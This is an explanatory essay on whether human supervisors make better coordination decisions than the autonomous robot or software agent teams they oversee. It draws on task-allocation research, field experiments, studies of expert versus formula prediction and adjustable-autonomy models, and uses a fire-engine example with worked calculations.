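# Whether human supervisors make better coordination decisions than the agent teams they oversee

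## Teams of autonomous agents and the people who supervise them

An agent is a robot or a program that chooses its own actions, and an agent team is several agents working towards a shared goal. Researchers have built such teams for disaster relief, warehouse work, construction and flying groups of uncrewed aircraft. Many teams have a supervisor, a person who oversees the team and can change what it does. A common reason for having one is the belief that a person will sometimes choose better than the agents. Researchers have tested this belief less than one might expect for choices about how the team's work fits together.

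Suppose an earthquake has started fires across a city, and an agent drives each fire engine. Scerri, Johnson and colleagues (2003), in *Getting Robots, Agents and People to Cooperate*, built a similar system in which agents drove fire trucks around a simulated city, looking for fires and trying to put them out, while a human played the fire chief. An engine's agent can pick a route or aim a hose without consulting anybody. But sending four engines to the refinery and one to the school is a coordination decision, because the right destination for each engine depends on where the others go. Giving up on a burning warehouse to free its engines for somewhere else is also a coordination decision.

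### Why the best plan costs too much

With three fire engines and two fires, each engine can go to the first fire, go to the second or stay put. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans, and a computer can score them all and keep the best. But the number of plans grows quickly. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the number of tasks plus one, raised to the power of the number of robots.

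| Engines | Fires | Possible plans | Time to score them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 27 | next to nothing |
| 10 | 5 | about 60 million | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 5 | about 3.7 million billion | about 42 days |
| 50 | 25 | a 71-digit number | far longer than the age of the universe |

The best plan can be quick to find even when the number of possible plans is huge. If every fire needs exactly one engine, and each engine takes one fire, a 1955 technique called the Hungarian method finds the best plan without scoring every plan. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, ran it on an ordinary computer of the day and solved problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second, although the number of ways to pair them has more than 600 digits. The method works because each pairing of an engine with a fire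 has its own score, and the value of a plan is the sum of those scores.

That assumption fails for real fires. A refinery fire may need three engines at once, so sending only one or two achieves nothing. The group then needs a single score, which can't be found by adding up individual scores. A similar difficulty arises when there are more fires than engines, because each engine then needs a schedule and the order of its visits matters. Gerkey and Matarić showed that both versions are NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

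Large teams use coordination heuristics, which are fast rules that usually work but don't guarantee the best plan. The simplest is the greedy rule, which assigns the highest-scoring pair of engine and fire, then repeats with whatever remains. Suppose engine A scores 10 at the school and 9 at the warehouse, while engine B scores 9 at the school and 0 at the warehouse. The greedy rule sends A to the school for 10 points and leaves B with nothing useful to do. Sending A to the warehouse and B to the school would have earned 18. Gerkey and Matarić cite a proof that the greedy rule always earns at least half of the best total when each fire needs one engine, so this example is close to the worst case.

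The guarantee weakens when fires break out one at a time and engines cannot be recalled. The greedy rule is then guaranteed to achieve only a third of the value that a planner with perfect hindsight would have achieved, and no other rule can have a better guarantee without some forecast of future fires. Here, a person with some sense of what will happen next could in principle beat any rule that has no forecast.

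On average, heuristics do much better than their worst cases. Martin and colleagues split the robots and tasks into small clusters, solve each cluster exactly, then shuffle the clusters and repeat. On 500 simulated problems with 10 robots and 5 tasks, small enough to compute the true best plan, their method achieved 99.9% of the best possible value. It also ran on 1,000 robots and 500 tasks, where nobody can compute the best plan. A cruder rule, in which each robot joined whichever group it could help most, did far worse. With 50 robots, it achieved about 72% of the value of the best plan that any method found, because a robot adds no value by moving alone to a task that needs three.

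A supervisor has almost no room to improve on 99.9%, at least on the problem as it is modeled. But Martin and colleagues assume that the team has information on every location and every robot's abilities, and the exact value of every task. Gerkey and Matarić define an "optimal" plan as the best one given the information in the system, and they warn that leaving something relevant out of the scores can do serious damage. If the fire chief knows that the warehouse stores solvents but the scores don't include this, the plan with the best score may be bad for the city. Any advantage a person has over a good heuristic probably comes from gaps like this in the system's information.

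### Passing a task from agent to agent

The clustering method, as Martin and colleagues tested it, also needs all the information in one place, which engines scattered across a damaged city may not have. In 2003 Scerri and colleagues were already moving away from two simpler schemes. Letting the first volunteer take a job produced poor matches, and auctioning every job overloaded the communication channels once teams grew large.

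Their later systems used tokens. Wang, Lewis and Scerri, in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, describe the arrangement, in which every team member has a proxy, a piece of software that handles coordination for it. For a warehouse fire it would work like this:

1. An agent detects the fire, and its proxy creates a token for each engine the fire needs. A token is a small message that stands for one job.
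2. The proxy sends the token to one of the teammates it has a link with.
3. The proxy that receives it checks whether its own engine is capable enough for this job and whether the engine is free.
4. If the answer to both is yes, the engine takes the job. Otherwise the proxy passes the token on, and the next one makes the same check.

How capable an agent is depends on the job. Scerri, Farinelli and colleagues (2004), in *Allocating Roles in Extreme Teams*, point out that all fire fighters can put out fires, but how quickly they can deal with a given fire depends on how far away they start. Suppose the team wants an engine within 15 minutes of the warehouse. The token goes first to engine 4, which is busy at the school, and then to engine 9, which is free but 25 minutes away. Engine 2 is free and 12 minutes away, so it takes the job, and the token never reaches engine 6, which is idling three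 minutes from the warehouse.

The team chooses an engine with a handful of messages and without anyone needing a full picture of the city, but it accepts the first engine that is good enough. With a stricter limit, the team would have ruled out engine 2 and perhaps found engine 6, but the fire would have burned longer while the token travelled.

The basic rule also has a weakness when jobs lie far apart, because an engine's ability to take on another fire depends on the fires it has already accepted. Okamoto, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Allocating Spatially Distributed Tasks in Large, Dynamic Robot Teams*, gave robots better rules for deciding whether to accept another task, and these beat a naive version of the token method by a wide margin. A human supervisor has to beat the agents-alone baseline, which is the result the same team gets on the same problem with no supervisor, and that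 baseline rises whenever someone writes a better heuristic. A person who improves the results of a team using the naive token rule might therefore add nothing to a team using the 2011 rules.

### Letting a person decide some of it

A supervisor cannot make all of a team's coordination decisions because there are too many and they come too fast. The usual compromise is adjustable autonomy, in which agents vary how much they decide for themselves and hand particular decisions to a person. Each handover, in either direction, is called a transfer of control.

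An early formal treatment is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002). The researchers used their own institute as the test bed, where software assistants called Fridays rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers for more than six months. A Friday often had no information on whether its user would make it to a meeting on time, and the user, who did know, would not tolerate constant questions.

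Earlier designs had the agent make a single choice, either to decide for itself or to ask a person and wait. This failed badly when Scerri and colleagues tried it in a team. A user who does not reply holds up everyone else due at the meeting, as well as the agent that asked. In the fire example, an engine's agent asks the chief whether to abandon the warehouse, but the chief is on another call, and the engines that were to follow sit idle. An agent that never asks avoids the delay but may make a serious mistake.

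Choosing who decides means weighing decision quality (the expected value of a choice, ignoring any loss from delay) against what the team loses while the decision is pending. Scerri and colleagues replaced this single choice with a planned sequence. An agent might try to decide, then buy time by telling teammates of a delay, then ask the user, and take the decision back if no answer comes.

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) still list deciding when to act, ask, wait or transfer control among the difficulties of current systems, including assistants built on large language models. They add that referring a decision to a person does not help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

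### The 2004 study

*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended adjustable autonomy from the office to large teams of uncrewed aircraft with a few people in charge. A Friday, the office agent, can identify the decisions that concern its user, but in a team this large no agent has enough information to tell which of the many decisions under way most needs a person's attention.

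Their solution was to make each piece of coordination work a separate job held by an agent. Finding an engine for the warehouse becomes an item an agent can inspect, separate from putting out the fire. If the token has been travelling for a long time and nobody has accepted it, the agent holding it can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the rest of the city. When an agent's reasoning about such an item suggested that human input might be useful, the team marked it as a flagged decision, meaning a coordination decision that a person might improve. A flag shows only that the agents' rule is working poorly, so a person may not do better.

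A small program then carried the flagged decision around the team, along with a plan for whom to ask and how long to wait. It either returned a person's answer or made the decision itself. Scerri and colleagues said this gave people responsibility for key decisions "without risks to the coordination due to slow responses".

The initial results came from many aircraft interacting with a few people. The design assumes that people have useful expertise, and it uses flags and waiting plans to draw on that expertise without delaying the team.

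Even when a flagged decision reaches a person in time, that person may not choose better than the agents would have. To show that they did, an experiment has to compare the supervised team's result with that of the agents working alone.

Wang and colleagues had 14 paid participants search a simulated damaged building for victims with three robots. In one 20-minute trial the robots explored and cooperated on their own initiative, and in the other they waited for orders. Participants found more victims when the robots could act on their own, which is evidence that autonomy helps a supervisor. The experiment did not test the robots without a supervisor, so it cannot show whether the supervisor helped them coordinate. Wang and colleagues did not credit coordination with the improvement, because the cooperation was very limited, mostly keeping robots from exploring the same places twice, and the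 autonomous robots also gained path planning.

In the experiment, participants who said they trusted the robots and changed the robots' plans only when they had time to spare found more victims than those who changed plans more often. This is only a hint that intervening less can work better, because there were just 14 participants and the trusting ones also reported handling the interface better.

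### Better decisions, authority and blame

People often conflate three questions about supervisors: who decides better, who is entitled to decide, and who answers for the result. In *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study of people placed inside automated decisions, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles such a person can have. One is correcting errors. Others concern justifying the decision, the dignity of the people it affects, and accountability. Only the corrective role depends on the person choosing better than the machine.

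The fire chief example shows that decision quality, authority and blame are separate questions. Residents may want a public official to have the authority to choose which district gets the last engine, even if a heuristic would save more buildings. If the chief had only ten seconds and a frozen map, blaming the chief for the outcome seems unfair, whether the choice was good or bad. A main concern of *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) is the law's tendency to scapegoat the person in the loop for failures outside that person's control.

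One of the usual arguments for giving a person authority over an agent team is that human supervisors make better coordination decisions. Finding out whether they do would either give that argument some support or remove it, but it would not settle who should have authority.

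## The case that people make better coordination decisions

People who hold this view argue that supervisors handle unplanned events better than planning programs do. A program can account only for what its designers thought to include, while a person can see that something has changed and set a new goal. Proponents accept that the program is faster, and usually better at working out which vehicle should do which task. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) calls human management of automated planners critical, because planners cannot always find an accurate solution for every combination of events.

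Their experiment also provides the best quantitative evidence for this view. Participants supervised four simulated uncrewed vehicles, three that searched for moving targets and one that carried weapons. The vehicles divided tasks by bidding for them and planned their own search paths. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, the system offered a new schedule, which the participant could accept or change. Participants could also order a search of any area that looked neglected. For comparison, one operator ran 27 trials, accepting every schedule almost instantly and adding no searches, which is close to having the agents work alone.

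The participants found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and at least 20% more at every scheduling interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground when schedules came every 30 or 45 seconds. They made no measurable difference to tracking targets already found or the number of hostile targets destroyed.

Those figures describe good collaborators rather than typical ones. Cummings and colleagues analysed only the nine of 31 participants who followed the instruction to check each new schedule, and those nine had outperformed the rest. The baseline also depended on the interval. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when the interval was longer, probably because they searched in their spare time and had more of it. At 120 seconds the participants no longer covered more ground than the baseline, but they still found more targets, which suggests that they were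 choosing better places to look and better times to go back.

The gap was smaller a decade later with real robots. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran 12 half-hour searches at an outdoor test site with three or four ground robots. Half the searches had a supervisor who could intervene at any time, and in the other half the same two people only confirmed what the robots had found. The supervised teams found 90 of 96 hidden objects and the robots alone found 81. Most of the difference came from one pair of searches, in which the supervised team found 14 of 16 objects and the robots alone found 7. In each of the other five pairs, the totals differed by at most three. Some of the gain came from something other than coordination, since a supervisor could also drive a robot by hand or correct the recorded position of a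 find.

### Three decisions an agent team can flag

Totals like these don't show which decisions people improved. The 2004 system that Scerri and colleagues built singled out individual decisions, flagging one when nobody could take a task, when a team member had nothing to do, or when a plan was running longer than expected.

Suppose the refinery fire needs three engines and has two, and every agent on the team has turned down the token for the third. By default the token keeps travelling, and the two engines at the refinery achieve nothing while they wait. The chief could let the search go on, accept an engine that is further away than the team's limit allows, pull one off another fire, or abandon the refinery and free the two engines. The best choice depends on how soon an engine will come free and how fast the fire will spread. Waiting five minutes makes sense if the school fire is nearly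 out, but wastes two engines if the school fire will burn all night. Scerri and colleagues call human experience far superior for estimating how a situation will change, and such estimates matter most in decisions like this one.

An idle engine raises a similar problem. By default, its agent waits for a token it can accept. The chief could leave the engine where it is, send it to refuel, or move it to a district where the next fire seems likely. One of Robinson and colleagues' supervisors saw a similar situation during a mission without intervention. The other robots had taken the large open areas, so one robot was left checking nooks and crannies while a whole section of the course stayed unexplored. The supervisor would have sent that robot to the unexplored section. The mistake had little effect, as the robots still found 14 objects, compared with 15 for the supervised team on the same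 course.

A person can also decide before the mission starts what idle vehicles will do. In the system that Cummings and colleagues tested, the supervisor chose in advance whether each vehicle would circle or search when it had time to spare. Part of the benefit of human judgement about idle team members may therefore come from one good standing rule rather than from case-by-case decisions.

When a plan runs long, the agents carry on by default until it succeeds or meets a condition for dropping it. The chief could send help, change the method or call the crews off. An experienced chief might remember that warehouse fires that last this long usually have something feeding them. Or the chief might hear over the radio that a water main has burst, a cause the engines' agents cannot sense.

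The pair of missions with the most uneven results in Robinson and colleagues' experiment involved a stall of this kind. The researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. In the unsupervised mission, a robot got through a tight spot beside a chair and then stopped because its software generated no task on the far side. The supervisor thought that briefly driving the robot by hand, or giving it a couple of points on the map to aim for, would have got it moving again.

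Recognising a stall takes some skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of one robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to head for, and the researchers then simulated how much ground it would cover. Novices stepped in early, and on average their help made no significant difference. People with more experience gave the robot time to free itself, and when they did intervene, it covered more ground than it would have alone.

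In one tunnel, though, the robot did better without help. It kept moving for most of the mission, and its main error was to choose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Few participants noticed. The study bears on coordination only indirectly, because it used a single robot and only five participants counted as experienced. It does suggest that people are better at spotting a robot that has stopped than one that is moving but doing the wrong thing. If so, it makes sense to flag overlong plans for a supervisor, who might otherwise see no sign of a problem.

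The model that Scerri and colleagues used fits this. It gives people the highest ratings for stopping overlong plans and lower ratings for decisions closely tied to the rest of the coordination. This ordering is plausible because the chief can often judge a failing plan by looking at that plan alone, but moving an engine to the refinery requires knowing what every other engine is doing. However, the model's ratings don't measure how well people actually choose. Although Scerri and colleagues were confident in human estimates of change, they left open whether people would make these decisions better overall.

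Designers still give such decisions to people. In *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising robot fleets, a person can cancel a task, raise its priority or reassign a robot. In one demonstration, eight robots were working on a delivery with 18 parts when the supervisor took another robot off its task to help with three of the parts. The fleet adjusted to the order, but the demonstration did not show that the order improved the result.

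### Where an advantage could come from

A person might choose better than a coordination heuristic for any of five reasons. The reasons differ in how far they would still apply if the agents were given everything the person knows.

A supervisor's simplest advantage is information the agents lack, such as the chief's knowledge that the warehouse stores solvents. This advantage disappears once somebody enters the missing fact, but it can last a long time because much of what people know reaches them in forms that older agents could not use. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, changes in target priority reached the supervisor as chat messages.

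Supervisors would keep part of their advantage in foresight even if the agents had the same information. If a chief expects the wind to turn only because of a weather report, the agents could expect it too once they had the report. But if the chief also works out that the smoke will then close the main road, sharing the report wouldn't remove that advantage, although a better forecasting program might. It would take forecasting studies to establish whether people foresee such changes better, and the supervisors' own accounts are mixed. One supervisor, watching the robots work alone, wrongly predicted that their choice of paths would leave them too little time to cover the course.

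Experience is harder to classify, because a record of past missions is also information. If "the same information" includes a record of every fire the chief has attended, in a form software can learn from, the chief might lose much of the advantage. Without such a record, the chief keeps it. Robinson and colleagues' two supervisors had each taken part in about 100 missions, and one of them judged from the shape of a tunnel that a legged robot would search it better than the tracked one that went in. However, the nine successful participants in the 2012 experiment had no military experience and only about half an hour of training on the system, though they played more video games than average. Their contribution therefore didn't come from professional experience of such missions, but field exercises that use experienced people's strategies test the value of that experience more directly.

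A person may also see how a large problem divides into parts, even when the agents lack no information. The vehicles in the 2012 experiment kept a map of where undetected targets might be, and the participants could see it. The vehicles planned their search paths only four points ahead. Planning further would have taken too long, because the calculation grows exponentially with the length of the path and the vehicles replanned every second. A participant could look at the whole map, pick out a distant unsearched corner and send a vehicle there.

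This probably explains a good part of the 50%. Giving the agents more information would not have closed the gap, but faster computers or a better search method might have. Martin and colleagues' clustering method already splits large allocation problems into small ones without human help. But according to the survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), it is still unsettled when a team can carry out a proposed division of a task and when the division should go back to a supervisor.

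Finally, people may make better decisions because they know what the team's owners want, which the planner's formula for scoring plans may not fully capture. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, let supervisors change the formula during a mission. Some could pick only one goal at a time for the planner to pursue, while others could combine several. Those who could combine goals felt more confident and rated their own performance higher, but their missions did not go significantly better.

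An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues describe, makes that kind of result harder to interpret. Six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft, with instructions to favour valuable targets and short missions. By those two measures, the best plans came from the version in which people could not change the formula. The participants later explained that they had also weighed risk, each according to their own tolerance for it. Their plans may have been better than the scores suggest if the owners also cared about risk, but otherwise the participants were serving their own preferences at the owners' expense. A supervisor's ability to weigh what the instructions leave out is therefore an advantage only when the supervisor's aims match the owners'. Supervisors would lose that advantage if owners could write down everything they care about, but owners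 rarely can.

### If each advantage is real but small

If all five advantages are real but none is large, their combined effect would be less than their sum, because they overlap. For example, a chief who has heard about the burst water main will also forecast more accurately how long the fire will last, which is one gain rather than two.

The gain also applies only to the decisions a person makes. If a team makes 1,000 coordination decisions in a mission and flags 20, and a supervisor improves each of those by 5%, the mission improves by 0.1% when every decision matters equally. It improves by 2.5% when the flagged decisions account for half of the mission's value. The case for human supervision therefore depends heavily on whether the team flags the decisions that matter. Delay also reduces the gain. If a decision loses 5% of its value while the team waits for the supervisor, that loss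 cancels a 5% improvement in the choice.

A small average gain can also include a few large ones, and the real-robot missions seem to fit this pattern. In most of them the supervisor made little difference, and one supervisor said some hints to the robots probably hadn't been needed. But in one of the six missions, the supervised team found twice as many objects. If that pattern is typical, a supervisor is worth having mainly for the rare mission that goes badly wrong, and should leave the agents alone the rest of the time. The supervisors reached much the same conclusion after watching the robots work unaided.

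Cummings and colleagues' argument for human supervisors is based on failures that designers haven't seen yet. A sceptic can object that engineers will fix each failure once they have seen it, so a robot that stops beside a chair today will have better software next year and the supervisor will lose the advantage on that course. The supervisor would still be useful for unfamiliar failures, as long as people handle them better than the agents do.

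## The case for leaving coordination to the agents

People who would leave coordination to the agents can accept that a supervisor sometimes has information the software lacks, but they argue that the agents make better decisions over a whole mission. Supervisors also change decisions that were already good, and they often work from old or incomplete information. When they find a better way to handle a situation, an engineer can often turn it into a rule. On this view, people should set the team's goals and let the agents decide who does what.

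### A partial and late picture

Suppose the fire chief has 100 engines and spends five seconds checking on each. A full round takes more than eight minutes, so by the end the chief's information about the first engine is eight minutes old. The engines' jobs also have to fit together, and with 100 engines there are 4,950 pairs whose jobs could conflict.

Designers of drone control systems face the same difficulty. According to *FleetScape* (2026), operators of larger fleets must switch attention between individual drones and the mission as a whole, which can weaken their grasp of the situation. *GURU* (2026) points to a lack of time, because a person giving orders one after another cannot choose routes, resolve collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for every aircraft before the situation changes again.

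Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested one small part of this. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the flock grew or shrank by two or four drones between clips, but it fell when the flock grew by eight or more. The task involved no coordination decisions, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring of this kind.

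Field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provide the best evidence on the other side. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied swarm commanders at US Army urban training sites. The commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this lasted only a few minutes at a time and that the commander completed the missions. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier experiments with ground robots, adding robots had raised the human's workload and often reduced overall performance.

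One person can supervise 100 robots, at least with the right software. But completing the missions does not show that the commander did better than the agents would have done alone, and in some other experiments supervisors have lowered a team's performance.

A better reply is that the agents also have incomplete information. In the token system, the agent that accepts the warehouse job has no information about the idle engine three minutes away. A chief with an old map might know about it. If the team flags the decisions that need attention, the chief does not have to check all 100 engines. Whether the chief can help then depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. An eight-minute-old map is good enough if the nearby engine has been idle for half an hour, but not if engines take new jobs every few seconds.

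### Writing a better heuristic

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe raised another objection to their own 2004 design. A team can flag a decision only if its software can detect that the coordination heuristic is doing badly. But if the software can detect this reliably, an engineer can usually write a better heuristic for that situation, and the team no longer needs to ask anyone.

The refinery fire is still one engine short. Suppose the team has flagged this kind of decision 40 times, and the chief has nearly always waited five minutes and then sent the two engines elsewhere. An engineer can add that as a rule: if no third engine accepts within five minutes, release the other two. The agents then do what the chief would have done without waiting for an answer, so the chief no longer has an advantage on that decision.

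The same thing can happen wherever people compete with formulas. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, suggest looking at the cases where an expert did better than a formula, and adding to the formula the kinds of data the expert claims to have used.

The objection works only when the situation is recognisable and calls for roughly the same response each time. A flag often marks a symptom that could have several causes. Suppose a warehouse fire is still burning after 40 minutes. If the crew is too small, the chief should send another engine. If a water main has burst, another engine that relies on the hydrants will not help. The engines' sensors may give the same readings in both cases, in which case no rule based on those readings can distinguish between the two. An engineer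 could connect the agents to the city's water-pressure gauges, but only after somebody realises that water pressure matters.

Rare failures are also hard to write rules for. If a failure happens once in 500 missions, an engineer has few examples to learn from, and a new rule may misfire in missions that only look similar. But if there are 50 kinds of rare failure, each occurring independently once in 500 missions, about one mission in ten would include at least one. A supervisor who handled half of these failures well could be worth having even if every common failure had its own rule.

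How much is left for the supervisor to do depends on the work. In a warehouse that runs the same way every day, engineers will probably catch most of the failures that matter. Engineers have fewer chances to learn from earthquakes, and each one damages a different city.

### Experts against simple rules

The argument so far assumes that people choose well when the software cannot. Research on expert judgement gives some reason to doubt this. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing predictions that experts made by thinking over a set of facts with predictions from fixed rules that combined the facts mechanically. He found about 20 studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl later reported that the rule had done at least as well as the experts in every one, after correcting a study that Meehl had originally scored for the experts.

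Some of the rules were very simple. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but they were much worse at predicting who would fail and left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and reading long files on them. A formula that used only a test score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

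William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 such studies in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2000. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary counts one side as clearly better when its lead is about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the mechanical method did clearly better in 64 studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The experts had at least as much information as the rule in every study, and more in most. Their experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the rule, and the eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common.

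Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. Suppose 100 warehouse fires look identical in the agents' data, and crews put out 70 of them within an hour. A rule that forecasts a 70% chance every time has an average squared error of 0.21. A chief who answers yes or no for each fire and is right 75 times has an error of 0.25. To beat the rule, the chief would need to be right at least 80 times. Since the fires look identical in the data, the chief would need information the rule doesn't have.

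Scoring by averages suits an agent team fairly well, because the team's result adds up over many decisions. But Recht points out that Meehl's conclusion covers only questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable facts. It applies to choosing whether to wait for a third engine or release the other two, but not to thinking of an option that nobody has listed. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. Rules based on past outcomes also become less reliable as conditions change, so a rule fitted to last year's fires may do badly after an earthquake.

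These studies are also hard to apply to agent teams because the meta-analysis covered predictions about health and human behaviour, and engineers wrote many coordination heuristics by hand, without fitting them to the results of past missions. The studies are better evidence for a team that has learned from its past results than for one using a 15-minute limit that an engineer guessed.

### The broken leg

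Meehl did allow for an exception. If a table of past behaviour shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, anyone who knows that the professor has a broken leg this Friday should ignore the table and predict a night at home. Likewise, a chief who knows about the solvents in the warehouse should overrule the agents.

Almost every case has something unusual about it, but most unusual facts don't change the right answer. Suppose a team makes 1,000 decisions, each with two options, and its rule gets 900 right. In 20 of the 100 wrong decisions, the supervisor can see a decisive fact that the rule doesn't take into account. Overriding only those 20 raises the total to 920. But suppose the supervisor also overrides 60 ordinary decisions that merely looked special. The rule would have got about 55 of those right, so the total falls to 870. That is lower than the rule's 900, even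 though the supervisor caught every real exception.

The chief may never notice the damage, because after sending an engine elsewhere, the chief can't see what would have happened under the agents' plan. A successful override may look like proof of good judgement even when that plan would have worked just as well. People who adjust computer-made sales forecasts also tend to intervene too often.

Bail decisions offer a large real-world test of human overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant before trial. It compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than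 random choice. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The weaker judges seem to have mistaken ordinary cases for broken-leg cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants who looked low-risk, even though the offence was almost no evidence about them. A fire chief who has just lost a building to a hidden gas leak might make the same mistake at the next few fires.

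But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference probably came from how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on factors such as mental health and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The better judges had no more years of experience than the others. Their success is the best reply to the argument from expert prediction, because it suggests that some people can tell a real exception from a false one. An organisation would still need to identify those people, and Meehl himself advised keeping a record of how often experts are right when they say that a case is different.

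### A good change that makes the team worse

Bail judges decide one case at a time, and releasing one defendant usually doesn't determine what happens to the next. Coordination decisions are harder to separate. Suppose three engines must each take one of three fires. The table shows how much value each engine would save at each fire.

| | School | Warehouse | Refinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine 1 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
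| Engine 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Engine 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The agents send engine 1 to the school, engine 2 to the warehouse and engine 3 to the refinery, which saves a total value of 8 + 9 + 7 = 24. The chief is watching the warehouse and notices that engine 1 would do better there than engine 2. Swapping the two engines raises the value saved at the warehouse from 9 to 10 and gives engine 1 the job it does best. But engine 2 then has to go to the school, where it saves only 3, so the total falls to 10 + 3 + 7 = 20.

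Once the chief has sent engine 1 to the warehouse, the best total the team can reach is 20. Moving engine 2 to the refinery and engine 3 to the school would give only 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. The chief has arrived at the same plan as the greedy rule, which would also have started with the 10. A person could check every plan for three engines, but with 20 engines, a supervisor who corrects one assignment at a time has little chance of seeing every knock-on effect.

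This argument is strongest when the agents' plan is already close to the best one. If the agents had used the greedy rule themselves, their plan would have scored 20, and a chief who swapped engines 1 and 2 would have gained 4. The argument also assumes that the scores are right. The chief may know about the solvents, which could make each unit of value saved at the warehouse worth more than the table shows. If each unit is worth more than five times as much, sending engine 1 there is the better plan.

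The chief could avoid much of the problem by correcting the warehouse's value and letting the agents plan again. They will keep the original plan if the warehouse matters twice as much as they assumed, and move engine 1 if it matters ten times as much. This works when the chief can express the missing fact as a change to the scores and the agents have time to replan.

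## The case for choosing the decision-maker one decision at a time

The arguments for people and for agents each rely on particular kinds of decision. A chief who knows about the solvents should overrule the agents on the warehouse, but should probably not swap two engines in a plan that the agents have balanced. Some researchers conclude that neither is better in general and that a team should choose the decision-maker for each decision separately. The choice can change while a decision is pending, because a chief who would have chosen well may take too long to answer.

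Scerri and colleagues gave this view its mathematics in 2002, while building the Fridays, the office assistants that rescheduled their users' meetings.

### What the agent weighs

In this model, an agent compares the possible decision-makers on decision quality and on how soon each is likely to answer. Response time is a probability distribution, since a user might reply in ten seconds or never. The agent also considers what the team loses while the decision is pending. This loss never shrinks as time passes, and it stops growing at a deadline. The agent may be able to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes, but doing so has its own disadvantages.

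The agent uses these figures to compare strategies. Scerri and colleagues write a strategy as a string of letters, with H for the human and A for the agent. In H(5)A, the agent asks the human and makes the decision itself if no answer comes within five minutes. To score a strategy, the agent takes each moment at which the decision might be made and subtracts the harm done by waiting until then from the quality of the decision. It then averages the results, weighting each by how likely that moment is, and follows the strategy with the highest average.

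An early version of the Fridays used H(5)A for every decision on which it had learned to ask the user. One of these agents wrongly cancelled the research group's weekly meeting when its user didn't answer within five minutes. Scerri and colleagues calculated that H(5)A works well when the user and the agent decide about equally well, but very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as good. A fixed limit also doesn't account for where users are. They took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer.

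### A worked example

Suppose the engines at the warehouse have flagged a decision about whether to stay or leave. The agents' choice would be worth 5 on average, and the chief's would be worth 8. The team loses 0.5 for each minute without a decision. The chief takes 4 minutes to answer on average, and the response time is exponential, so the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the team has already waited.

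If the agents decide immediately, they get 5. If they ask the chief and wait for as long as it takes, they lose 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average while waiting, and get 8 − 2 = 6. Asking is better whenever the gain in quality is greater than the loss per minute of waiting multiplied by the mean response time. Here the gain is 3, so asking would be worse if the chief took more than 6 minutes on average.

With these figures, the agents should never take the decision back. After ten minutes without a reply, waiting is still worth 6 and deciding now is still worth 5, not counting the loss from those ten minutes, which the team has incurred either way. Scerri and colleagues derived this result in general for cases where losses from waiting rise steadily and the chance of a reply stays constant.

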